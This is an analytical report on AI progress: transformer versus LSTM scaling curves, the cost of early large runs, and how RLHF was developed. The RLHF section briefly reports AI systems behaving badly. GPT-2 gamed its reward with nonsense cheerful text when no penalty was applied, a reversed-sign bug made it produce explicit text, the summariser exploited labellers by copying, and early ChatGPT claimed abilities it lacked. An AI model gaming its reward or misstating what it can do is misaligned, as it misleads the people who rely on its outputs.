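Gundlach and colleagues scored the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Text is not fully predictable, so some loss is unavoidable, and they estimated this minimum at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. If the trend is extended to the compute of leading models in 2017, the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much.

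These figures are approximate. Other passages of the same paper give 6.3 and 26 for the two measured gains, and reading the first directly from individual training curves gives 5.9. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting six FLOP per parameter per token. The fitted curve suggests that an LSTM would need about eight times that to come within 2.5 of the floor, so the 29-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation.

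The trend is clearer. Of the methods in these experiments, only the transformer had an advantage that depended strongly on scale. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 version hardly changed. The advantage of the Adam training procedure over stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simpler procedure it largely replaced, also hardly changed.

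This could change how people interpret past progress in AI methods. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of improvement implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for a gain of less than 10-fold, and others from published research account for a further gain of less than 10-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from scale.

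For the leading models of 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 21,400-fold total gain over the LSTM. Switching to the transformer contributed a factor of 846, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed nearly 10. Together these make up 91 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady arrival of new methods came from growth in compute, which made the transformer, a method from 2017, increasingly useful. Someone with a small machine could have used the transformer without getting most of the gain.

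### The view from 2005 and 2012

The fitted curves make it possible to estimate what early experimenters would have seen. With C as training compute in FLOP, the loss above the floor is:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's curve starts higher but falls faster. The gain at C follows from finding how much compute brings the transformer to the loss that the LSTM reaches with C:

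gain ≈ C^0.28 ÷ 4,200

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. The table applies this formula to machines of the period, running at 25 per cent of peak speed. The calculation is original and uses rounded coefficients, which give values about 15 per cent below the published 7.9 and 29. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

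| Compute for one run, FLOP | Machine and time | Gain over the LSTM | Reduction in perplexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | One BlueGene/L node (2005), 20 hours | 2 | 24% | Extrapolation |
| 10¹⁵ | One BlueGene/L node, 8 days | 4 | 36% | Extrapolation |
| 10¹⁶ | One GTX 580 (2012), 7 hours | 7 | 43% | Within the range of the fit |
| 10¹⁷ | One GTX 580, 3 days | 14 | 46% | About the size of the largest LSTM run |
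| 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | All of BlueGene/L, 22 hours | 45 | 48% | Extrapolation |

A BlueGene/L node was probably about as fast as a good desktop computer of 2005, so the first two rows are a fair guide to what an ordinary researcher could have tried. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for the 2017 transformer.

The two extrapolations for 2005 are the least secure. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. At their ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 650,000 parameters, less than half the size of the smallest transformer in the comparison. The curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be better, but they are not reliable that far down. Still, the gains for 2005 do not depend heavily on the exact slopes. If both designs keep their fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the transformer's exponent changes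 so that the gap between the exponents widens or narrows by a quarter, the gain is between 1.4 and 2.9 at 10¹⁴ FLOP and between 3 and 5 at 10¹⁵.

A twofold gain could easily have disappeared in 2005. The transformers in the experiments used AdamW, which did not exist then. Gundlach and colleagues' transformer needed 1.67 times as much compute when trained with SGD. Lacking Adam would have hurt LSTMs less, because the best ones before the transformer mostly did without it. Dividing the transformer's gain by 1.67 leaves only about 1.2 times at 10¹⁴ FLOP and 2.2 times at 10¹⁵. An inventor who also chose a poor learning rate could easily have concluded that the LSTM was better.

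On all of BlueGene/L, the transformer's advantage would have been large enough to show despite some mistakes. But Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD when each step used more than 128 passages. That would have been a serious problem on BlueGene/L, because keeping so many nodes busy requires processing many examples at a time. Someone would also have had to request the machine based on small experiments that showed little.

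The usual test data could also have hidden the advantage. At 40 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP needs about 80 million tokens of text. The Penn Treebank, long a standard test for language models, has about a million words. Comparing the designs on it would have meant repeating the text dozens of times, and the result might have depended mainly on which design was less prone to memorising. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older language models overfitted in this way. Their own LSTM did better without dropout, the usual remedy, because it had plenty of text.

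All this weakens the case that researchers would have adopted the transformer in 2005 if they had thought of it. They would have had to run it on serial processors and develop a training procedure that didn't exist yet, for a design that saved half the compute in a careful test. It would have been one of many mildly promising ideas, and they could reasonably have moved on to another.

By 2012, the transformer's advantage would have been large enough to notice. Runs of a few hours to a few days on a single gaming card would have shown a 7- to 14-fold gain. At the rate of hardware progress that Cireşan and colleagues described, getting an eightfold gain from better chips would have taken three to four and a half years. The difference in perplexity would have been even easier to notice, since the curves imply about 190 for the LSTM and 110 for the transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

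Anyone who had all the necessary techniques and enough text could therefore probably have seen the advantage on 2012 chips. But nobody had all the techniques, since Adam and some of the others were still two or three years away. The delay from 2012 to 2017 looks mostly due to missing ideas, though finding and combining them took experiments, which themselves needed computing power.

The comparison may have used a weak LSTM. It had a single layer, while the LSTM translator of 2014 had four. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size they tested, but these models were small, and more layers might help larger ones. They found very little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs. The field took years to find good settings for large transformers, and a similar effort for LSTMs might narrow the measured gap or even change its slope. A stronger LSTM would make the transformer's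 early advantage even smaller.

The experiments used passages of 128 tokens, which may have favoured the LSTM. Ho and colleagues suggest that transformers may do relatively better on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. This possible bias matters less for 2005 or 2012, when long passages would have taken a lot of computing time to train on.

### Other estimates of the gain

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer, using published results instead of new experiments. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They estimated the gain at 7.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) and described it as equivalent to nearly two years of progress in methods.

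Gundlach and colleagues give a different figure for the same study, writing that Ho and colleagues estimated a 60-fold gain. That number appears to come from OpenAI's comparison of the transformer with the 2014 translator, which found a 61-fold saving. Ho and colleagues cite that comparison as an example of how to measure such a gain, but it isn't their own estimate.

Ho and colleagues' figure of 7.2 is close to the 7.9 from the small experiments only by coincidence. Their figure applies to models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 10²² it falls only to 6.6. It hardly changes because their formula assumes that the transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every size, estimated from the data as 4.6 per cent. The formula would therefore average out a gain that was small on early machines and large on later ones. At 10²² FLOP, the curves from the LSTM experiments give a gain of about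 340, roughly 50 times Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Neither number is reliable at that scale. One comes from a formula that nearly rules out the effect, and the other extends a line to 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Ho and colleagues warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models, and that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. They also tried formulas in which the slopes could differ, and these fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

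Sanderson and colleagues classify methods by how much their benefit depends on scale. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. They classify rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent and the transformer as compute-dependent.

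They tested the distinction by adding methods to two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design. The compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse, but the larger model did about as well with them as without them. This supports the idea that some good methods look bad on small machines. But the experiment started from a transformer, so it can't show how the transformer itself would have compared with an LSTM.

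For that comparison, Sanderson and colleagues use results from the original transformer paper and calculate a 20- to 50-fold gain. The lower figure is the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of an earlier translation system divided by the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ of the smaller transformer. They describe this as an English-to-French comparison, but in the transformer paper the earlier system's figure is for English to German. The upper figure is 1.2 × 10²¹ divided by the larger transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

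In both cases the earlier system was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles use a lot of compute for a modest improvement. The best earlier single model for English to German took 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller transformer scored higher with a sixth of that. On English to French, the smaller transformer scored below the best earlier models. The same paper can therefore support a 50-fold gain or no gain, depending on the language and the earlier model used for comparison.

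A sixfold reduction in compute relative to a single model is close to what the small language-modelling experiments found, although the translation runs were far larger. The translation baselines were also stronger, since the leading systems of 2017 were deep networks with attention, not single-layer LSTMs. This is one reason to suspect that the transformer's advantage grew steeply partly because the baseline was a plain LSTM.

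### Whether LSTMs with attention would have filled the gap

If the transformer had been invented later or not at all, researchers would still have had networks that combined an LSTM with attention. Participants in a 2021 online debate about the pace of AI progress disagreed about whether these networks would have done the same job.

One side held that the field would have stalled without the transformer. Hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because larger ones gained too little from the extra compute. In a study of speech models, transformers were about twice as efficient as LSTMs in the range tested, and their lead grew with scale. On this view, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen disappointing results and stopped, and other companies would not have built the large models that followed the real GPT-3.

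The other side replied that the absence of a better LSTM doesn't show what would have happened without the transformer. That depends on what other research people would have done and on which idea is assumed to be missing. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017. The loss would have been large if attention itself had never caught on, but that is strange to imagine after its success in translation. If only the step of removing the recurrence was missing, many people were in a position to take it, and the delay might have been short.

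For plain LSTMs, the later experiments favour the first side. Extending the fitted curves suggests that an LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would have performed like a transformer trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI lists for GPT-2. This estimate is rough, because it extends the curves to about three million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. It also does not apply to LSTMs with attention, which Gundlach and colleagues did not train.

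SHA-RNN, which Stephen Merity developed in 2019, is a closer match for the missing alternative. It adds a single attention component to an LSTM, and Merity trained it on one GPU. The hybrid was slightly behind transformers on a test of compressing text from Wikipedia. *Language Modeling on One GPU* reports that it needed 1.068 bits per character, 8 per cent more than the 0.99 for Sparse Transformer, a large transformer with about twice as many parameters. Transformer-XL, another transformer, did better than SHA-RNN with fewer parameters.

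One researcher's result on a single GPU suggests that LSTMs with attention had not reached their limit by 2017. These hybrids might have kept language models improving for a few years at moderate scale. The largest training runs would have been harder, even if a hybrid had matched the transformer's performance with the same amount of computation, because its LSTM would have left thousands of expensive chips partly idle.

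## GPT-style scaling: whether anyone would have paid for the run

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and used about 160 times as much compute. Once the transformer existed, the main thing missing was the belief that a much larger run would be worth its price. A sponsor needed grounds for that belief, and these may have come from expensive experiments, so it isn't clear that anyone could have formed it years earlier. GPT-style scaling was limited by ideas if people could have worked out the value of a large run from experiments they could already afford, and by compute if they first had to see results that only cheaper machines made possible.

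By the estimates above, the price of a GPT-2-sized run fell from about $24 million in 2005 to about $120,000 in 2012. A sponsor would have needed strong evidence to pay for the run in 2005, but by 2012 a manager at a large company might have approved it out of curiosity.

### Small steps and a feedback loop

In 2005 the transformer did not exist, and no one who owned a supercomputer was interested in language models. Dynomight accepts this but asks why nobody had invented the transformer and why nobody was building giant computers for language.

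Dynomight's answer is a feedback loop. Two decades ago, language models were not very good. As computing became cheaper, people could experiment with more demanding models, and some promising results drew in more researchers, who had more ideas. Better models then attracted money for more computing, which made further experiments possible. On this account, cheaper computing started the cycle that eventually produced a plan for GPT-style scaling, and also made that plan cheaper to carry out.

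The loop also explains why progress came in small steps. Nobody knew what a good language model would cost or what it would be worth, so a research group could justify only a modest advance on its last experiment. Dynomight compares this with the Romans, who had no reason to explore the Atlantic but might have learned to build great ships if they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from a mid-Atlantic island.

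Dynomight imagines a civilisation that rebuilds the technology of 2005 and remembers that 10²¹ FLOP is enough for useful text. The guess that it would build a language model early depends on its people knowing both how much computation is needed and that the result would be useful. If they remembered only that statistical models of text eventually become useful, they could not tell whether success would take a week on a desktop computer or more machines than the world could build. If they remembered only the number, they would have no reason to use that much computation. Knowing both removes the risk that a run will be far too small or its product worthless.

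The builders would still have needed a method, and the first one they tried might have disappointed them. If the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models hold at this scale, an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would perform like a transformer trained with about 5.5 × 10¹⁸, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-1's training compute. Unless the builders knew that something better was possible, they could reasonably have given up.

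But the civilisation remembers the result of a successful experiment, and nobody in 2005 could have obtained that result by thinking harder. The thought experiment is a good argument that the belief was valuable, but whether anyone could have reached it depends on the evidence available at the time.

### What earlier language models had shown

*First Tragedy, then Parse* describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google, who showed that translation quality rose steadily as the system's language model learned from more text. The largest version used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. Researchers had ignored the growth in computing power for too long, but then caught up quickly. By 2007, Brants, Popat and colleagues had trained a model on 2 trillion tokens (*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*), nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 processed.

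These were n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2008), a patent application by the same group (Brants, Popat and colleagues), explains the method. To estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "the red", the system divides the number of times all three words have appeared in sequence by the number of times the first two have. If the full sequence has never appeared, the system uses a shorter one and applies a penalty.

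More text fills gaps in such a table, but a model that counts five-word sequences still ignores everything before the last four words. Counting much longer sequences does not help, because long passages hardly ever occur twice. No amount of scaling would have turned this method into GPT-2. Scaling it also became a discouraging investment, because each equal gain in translation quality required twice as much text, and after 2007 that meant paying for twice the hardware or waiting for it to get cheaper. Well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere.

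Google's success with a trillion words doesn't show that the same machines could have trained a large neural network, because counting takes very little arithmetic per word. A thousand cores, each as fast as a BlueGene/L node and running at a quarter of peak speed, would have needed more than 20 years to complete GPT-2's training run.

Neural networks could in principle use longer contexts, and by 2010 they were beating n-grams where both could be trained. In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) roughly halved perplexity by combining several recurrent networks. A speech recogniser using their models made 18 per cent fewer word errors on Wall Street Journal recordings than one using an n-gram model trained on the same amount of text. They wrote that neural models were superior except for the heavy computation that training required. In a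 talk at Google, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, Mikolov (2012) called language modelling "an artificial intelligence problem" and covered text generation with these networks. Google therefore had the text and the machines, and had heard part of the case for neural language models.

albertzeyer and versteegen, two commenters on a programmers' forum, trace neural language models back to 2000 and recall how some later researchers handled the cost. The popular 2013 method word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, left out the hidden layers of earlier networks so that it could train quickly on a lot of text. Its developers chose more text over a more capable network. One of the commenters also remarks that as late as 2015 nobody thought scaling up would work as well as it did.

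At least one group had considered training a much larger model. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained a network to predict text one character at a time. Its output was mostly grammatical, and it could close a bracket opened 30 characters earlier, but the sentences made little sense. Given "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". At the end of the paper, they suggested that with billions of connections, brute force alone might be enough for much better results, though this would take considerably more computing power.

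They could have estimated the cost of a larger run. Their network had 4.9 million parameters and trained for five days on eight GPUs, nearly four times as many card-days as AlexNet took a year later. A network with a billion parameters would have needed almost three years on the same cards, or about 570 years if the training text had grown in proportion. The benefit was much harder to estimate, and their own results were mixed. Increasing the Wikipedia text about tenfold without enlarging the network improved its score only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character. A compression program built from many hand-picked components scored 1.51 with the smaller amount of text.

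By 2013 some researchers were saying that language models had to grow. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) introduced a shared test collection because methods that worked on small texts had to scale up to be useful for speech recognition and translation. It also reported a recurrent language model that its creators believed was the largest yet.

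In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues then cut the best single-model perplexity on that collection from 51.3 to 30.0. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later helped to create the transformer. The group's best single network had 1.04 billion parameters, two-thirds as many as GPT-2. They trained it for three weeks on 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs, each rated at about 4.3 trillion FLOP/s. If the GPUs ran at a quarter of peak speed, the training took roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is between the two estimates for GPT-1. Google was therefore paying for runs of GPT-1's size two years before GPT-1.

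This run did not lead to a GPT partly because Jozefowicz and colleagues were trying to set a benchmark record and valued language models mainly as components of other systems. The benchmark's creators had shuffled its sentences, so no network could learn from it how one sentence follows from another. The group knew that language models could pick up facts, and cited earlier ones that answered simple questions after training on film subtitles, but they tested their large model only on prediction. Keeping sentences in order and trying other tasks would have required little extra computing. The group found that "size matters", but GPU memory limited the size of their models.

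The evidence that came closest to a forecast was a set of curves from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. In every field the error fell along a smooth curve. For language models that predict words, the rule was:

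loss ∝ (amount of text)^(−0.066)

Doubling the training text lowers the loss by about 4.5 per cent, and halving the loss would take some 36,000 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the loss but didn't make it fall faster as text was added. Anyone who accepted that in 2017 would have expected the same slow returns from every design. But all their language models were recurrent, and Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. The best evidence available before GPT-1 may therefore have made scaling look less worthwhile than it was.

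The table sets these projects beside GPT-2. The sizes in gigabytes are approximate.

| Project | Text | Largest language model | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brants and colleagues, 2007 | 10,000 GB | A table of counts | Over 1,000 processor cores for Google's 2005 system |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | 0.1 to 1 GB | 4.9 million parameters | 8 GPUs for 5 days |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2016 | 4 GB | 1.04 billion parameters in the best model | 32 GPUs for 3 weeks |
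| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Up to 1.6 GB for word models | Grew with the text | About 50 GPU-years across all four fields |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 40 GB | 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

None of the earlier projects combined a large network with a large amount of text. The n-gram group had far more text than GPT-2 would need, and Jozefowicz and colleagues had a network of nearly the right size but a tenth of the text.

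Baidu researchers worked out what training a much larger LSTM would require. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) set a target of cutting perplexity from about 29 to 12, close to estimates of the limit for English. They projected that this would take 77 billion words and a network of 23.8 billion parameters. One pass through the text would take about 84 years on a single chip, which a more efficient LSTM and 2,048 chips could reduce to about a week. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 by then. Hestness and colleagues also mention that Google had said it wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, so the ambition was not unique to OpenAI.

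### Whether the text existed in 2005

A sponsor in 2005 would also have needed to find training text without the upvoted Reddit links that OpenAI later used. One of dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have found enough, but Google had processed about a trillion tokens from public web pages for its n-gram work by 2006, which largely resolves the doubt about quantity. That much text takes up roughly 5,000 gigabytes, over a hundred times GPT-2's 40 and nearly nine times GPT-3's 570.

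The quality of the text is a harder question. An n-gram model can learn from messy pages because it looks at only a few words at a time, but GPT-2 needed long stretches of readable prose. Reddit's votes were an easy way to find them. Google might have used the number of other sites linking to a page instead, and could have added news archives and books. This might not have worked as well, but it would not have required faster computers.

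Text was probably not the limit for a search company in 2005, but access to it was a bigger obstacle for everyone else. Google shared its trillion-token collection as counts of short word sequences, from which nobody could reconstruct whole documents. University researchers used much smaller collections. The largest that Sutskever and colleagues tried in 2011 were over one gigabyte, and the billion-word benchmark had about four gigabytes. A university group that believed in scaling would have had to collect its own text from the web.

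### The overhang argument of 2020

After GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones argued that spending on language models had fallen far behind what hardware allowed. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) defines an overhang as a period when people could build a powerful system but have not realised it. When someone realises it, the resulting system is much more capable than people expected.

Jones estimated that GPT-3's compute cost $5 million and guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital investment, a combined sum that Jones rounded to $100 billion. GPT-3's full cost was about 0.015 per cent of that. A model a hundred times larger might cost $1 billion or more, which these companies could also afford. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at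 a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from market.

The run might also have been possible on cheaper hardware. The $5 million estimate assumes data-centre chips at $10,000 each. Jones calculated that gaming cards could in theory do the same arithmetic for a fortieth of the price, but suspected that other bottlenecks made this impossible, since otherwise GPT-3 would have happened much sooner. That inference assumes that somebody would have built GPT-3 soon after it became affordable. If people hadn't believed in large language models, its late arrival would be weak evidence of such bottlenecks.

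Jones's price also gives a rough cost for the Baidu projection. If each $10,000 chip's cost is spread over one year, a week on 2,048 chips comes to about $400,000, before electricity and staff. A complete run might have needed several passes and many trial runs. Even so, the cost was small for a company of Baidu's size, and the larger uncertainty was what the model would be good for.

Commenters disagreed about why Google had not acted first. One argued that Google's researchers were too focused on practical products, while its sister laboratory DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide. In this commenter's view, OpenAI's rivals could easily have afforded the computing but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Another commenter pointed out that Google had trained T5, a transformer about eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size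 was a key to progress. Google and OpenAI therefore differed only in how strongly they believed in scaling.

Jones expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months. GPT-4, whose chips cost an estimated $400 million, arrived nearly three years later. Jones was right that companies would spend far more, but the delay suggests that engineering, chip supply or remaining doubts also mattered.

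As one commenter in the discussion describes them, the roboticist Hans Moravec's projections from around 1998 assumed that AI researchers would get supercomputers only after AI had proved itself, and until then would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000 to become powerful enough. AlexNet, which ran on two gaming cards, fits this pattern well. If Moravec was right, cheaper hardware brings advances forward even when a rich sponsor could have paid years earlier, because it lets people without sponsors produce the evidence that AI works.

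### How far thinking could have supplied the belief

Thinking was enough to produce the conjecture. Sutskever and colleagues had it in 2011, and anyone could have estimated a price by extrapolating from their training times. A faster thinker might also have decided to measure scaling curves sooner. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 study that trained simpler language systems on up to a billion words and appears to show the same kind of curve.

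But these curves predict how well a model will guess the next word, while a sponsor wants to know what the model will be able to do. Nobody had a theory connecting the two, and GPT-3's abilities surprised even specialists. To argue convincingly for a $5 million run, somebody first had to build a smaller model and find that it had begun to answer questions and summarise text without labelled examples. GPT-2 provided that evidence for roughly $43,000 of computing, by Karpathy's estimate.

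The belief therefore depended on intermediate results, but by 2016 some of these cost little compared with what companies were already spending. Researchers could have produced them sooner with better judgement about which text to use and what to test. An LSTM would have made a weaker demonstration than a transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the 2016 network's compute would have given results similar to a transformer's after training with about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a small fraction of GPT-1's compute.

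If researchers had been convinced of the value of scale as soon as the transformer existed, they might have produced GPT-3 a year or two sooner. GPT-3 appeared less than three years after the transformer paper, and OpenAI spent part of that time running experiments, gathering text and writing software. Saving much more time would have required inventing the transformer earlier as well. Even researchers who had thought of the transformer in 2005 would have struggled to justify a $24 million run, because the small experiments they could afford would barely have shown its advantage.

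## RLHF: whether it could have been developed on small models

GPT-3 was hard to use when OpenAI published it in May 2020. It continued whatever text it was given, so it might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. RLHF made GPT-3 follow instructions using about 2 per cent of the compute that pretraining had taken, yet ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The 2 per cent does not include pretraining GPT-3 itself, and researchers may have needed a model that good to learn that the method was worth developing. The small amount of compute therefore does not show that RLHF could have been developed years earlier.

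### What each step cost

InstructGPT's three steps were fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The model learned scores that fitted the rankings:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Statisticians have used this formula since 1952.

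| Step | Material | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of text | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Example answers | 12,725 prompts with written answers | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reward model | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | At most 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts, no human labels | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute used for pretraining, training on example answers, and reinforcement learning. The reward-model figure is this report's own upper bound, which assumes nine maximum-length answers for every prompt. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts reward-model training at 0.2 per cent, which looks too high because the reward model had only 6 billion parameters.

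These shares understate how much compute RLHF used. The reinforcement learning alone took nearly three times as much compute as GPT-2's training run. The reward model also began as a pretrained language model, and if that pretraining used 300 billion tokens, it took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, twice as much as the three later steps together.

### Why the method came in stages

Learning from human judgements is older than deep learning. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in 2008 and 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER dealt with much simpler settings, in which a program could learn the desired behaviour quickly. By 2012, a French group had used comparisons on small tasks where the reward was a weighted sum of features that programmers had chosen.

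On harder tasks, people could not have rated everything the network did, since it may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1 per cent of the network's behaviour and used the reward model to score the rest. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The reinforcement learning procedures they used dated from 2015 and 2016, so the same experiment would have been hard to run much earlier.

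Researchers applied RLHF to language soon after a suitable model existed. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a study of tuning it from human preferences that September. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues improved the method for summaries, working closely with the people who compared them. InstructGPT extended it to a wide range of instructions in early 2022.

### What OpenAI achieved with GPT-2

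Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. They first taught it to continue passages from books in a happier or more vivid style. People saw a passage with four continuations and picked the best. The reinforcement learning then maximised:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the original model)

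The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from ordinary language, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model earned high scores by producing nonsensical strings of cheerful words.

After the model was tuned with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time when judging happiness and 86 per cent when judging vividness. The reinforcement learning took very roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to an original estimate that counts each pass of the models over two million short texts. That is less than half of what the largest 2017 transformer needed.

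Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles, though it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. The people making the comparisons preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but preferred the first three sentences of the text to both.

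Copying at least kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 from each collection:

| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without tuning | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 | 19 |
| Trained on preferences | 26 | 29 |
| Trained on both | 11 | 20 |

The models that paraphrased more often swapped names or ran several sentences together into something false.

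This study is evidence that small models can respond to preference training. A few thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and a 124-million-parameter version learned a simulated preference from 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons. The training also had a strong effect when a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. People had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write it fluently whatever the prompt.

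The same study gave people little reason to expect ChatGPT. Ziegler and colleagues called their results mixed and blamed the quality of the human data. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the hired workers agreed with one another 46 per cent of the time, while the researchers did so 61 per cent of the time. Many workers may have looked for copied sentences because that was a fast way to check accuracy. Better labelling might have discouraged the copying, but a model of this size probably couldn't have paraphrased reliably instead.

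### Whether small models would have given any signal

In a 2025 online debate about SlowCorp and the other imaginary companies described earlier, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI research could accelerate, asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have been enough to develop RLHF, prompting, tool use and reasoning models. Tool use means letting a model call other programs, and reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Davidson thought that GPT-2 might have been too weak to learn these things, in which case the experiments would have given no signal. If so, a laboratory could not make up for a shortage of large experiments by running many small ones.

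The mathematics of RLHF gives one reason to take this seriously. For a given reward, Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible result of the reinforcement learning is:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

RLHF changes how often a model gives answers that it could already give. If the model almost never gives a good answer, people hardly ever see one to prefer, and there are almost no good answers for the reward to reinforce.

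*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows how rarely small models can produce good answers. It tested GPT-3 models on removing offensive words from a sentence with the help of written feedback. The models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.7 per cent and the largest 38.5 per cent. If people chose among four answers, at least one would be good in about 4 per cent of comparisons at the lowest success rate and 86 per cent at the highest. Improvements would also be hard to detect in small models. A method that raised the success rate by a quarter would add about 0.25 percentage points for the smallest model, less than the standard error of 0.3, but nearly ten points for the largest, where the standard error was 1.3.

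This evidence is indirect, because the models read the feedback in their prompt and were not trained on it. People can also rank four bad answers, and fine-tuning on example answers makes good answers more common before the ranking begins.

Davidson asked this question in reply to another participant, who found it implausible that lessons from smaller, but still large, experiments would stop carrying over to bigger models. That participant had also suggested that a lab could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. Davidson agreed that this might work. For RLHF, though, it would have meant settling for an assistant built on something like GPT-2.

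A third participant sided with Davidson, pointing out that many published ideas had helped small models but failed on large ones. He or she guessed that companies test new methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. Davidson's opponent replied that, taken strictly, this argument would make all past progress in methods irrelevant to much larger systems, yet people still use transformers and other inventions first tested on small models.

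RLHF raises a different worry, that a method might fail on small models and work on large ones. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that a larger model may transfer what it learns from one kind of data to another even if a model of GPT-2's size fails to, because small models have to rely more on memorisation. A weak model might learn almost any single skill with enough data, but a stronger model needs far fewer examples. In early versions of ChatGPT, roughly 30 examples taught the model to stop claiming it could do things like send emails, and it applied the lesson to abilities the examples had not covered.

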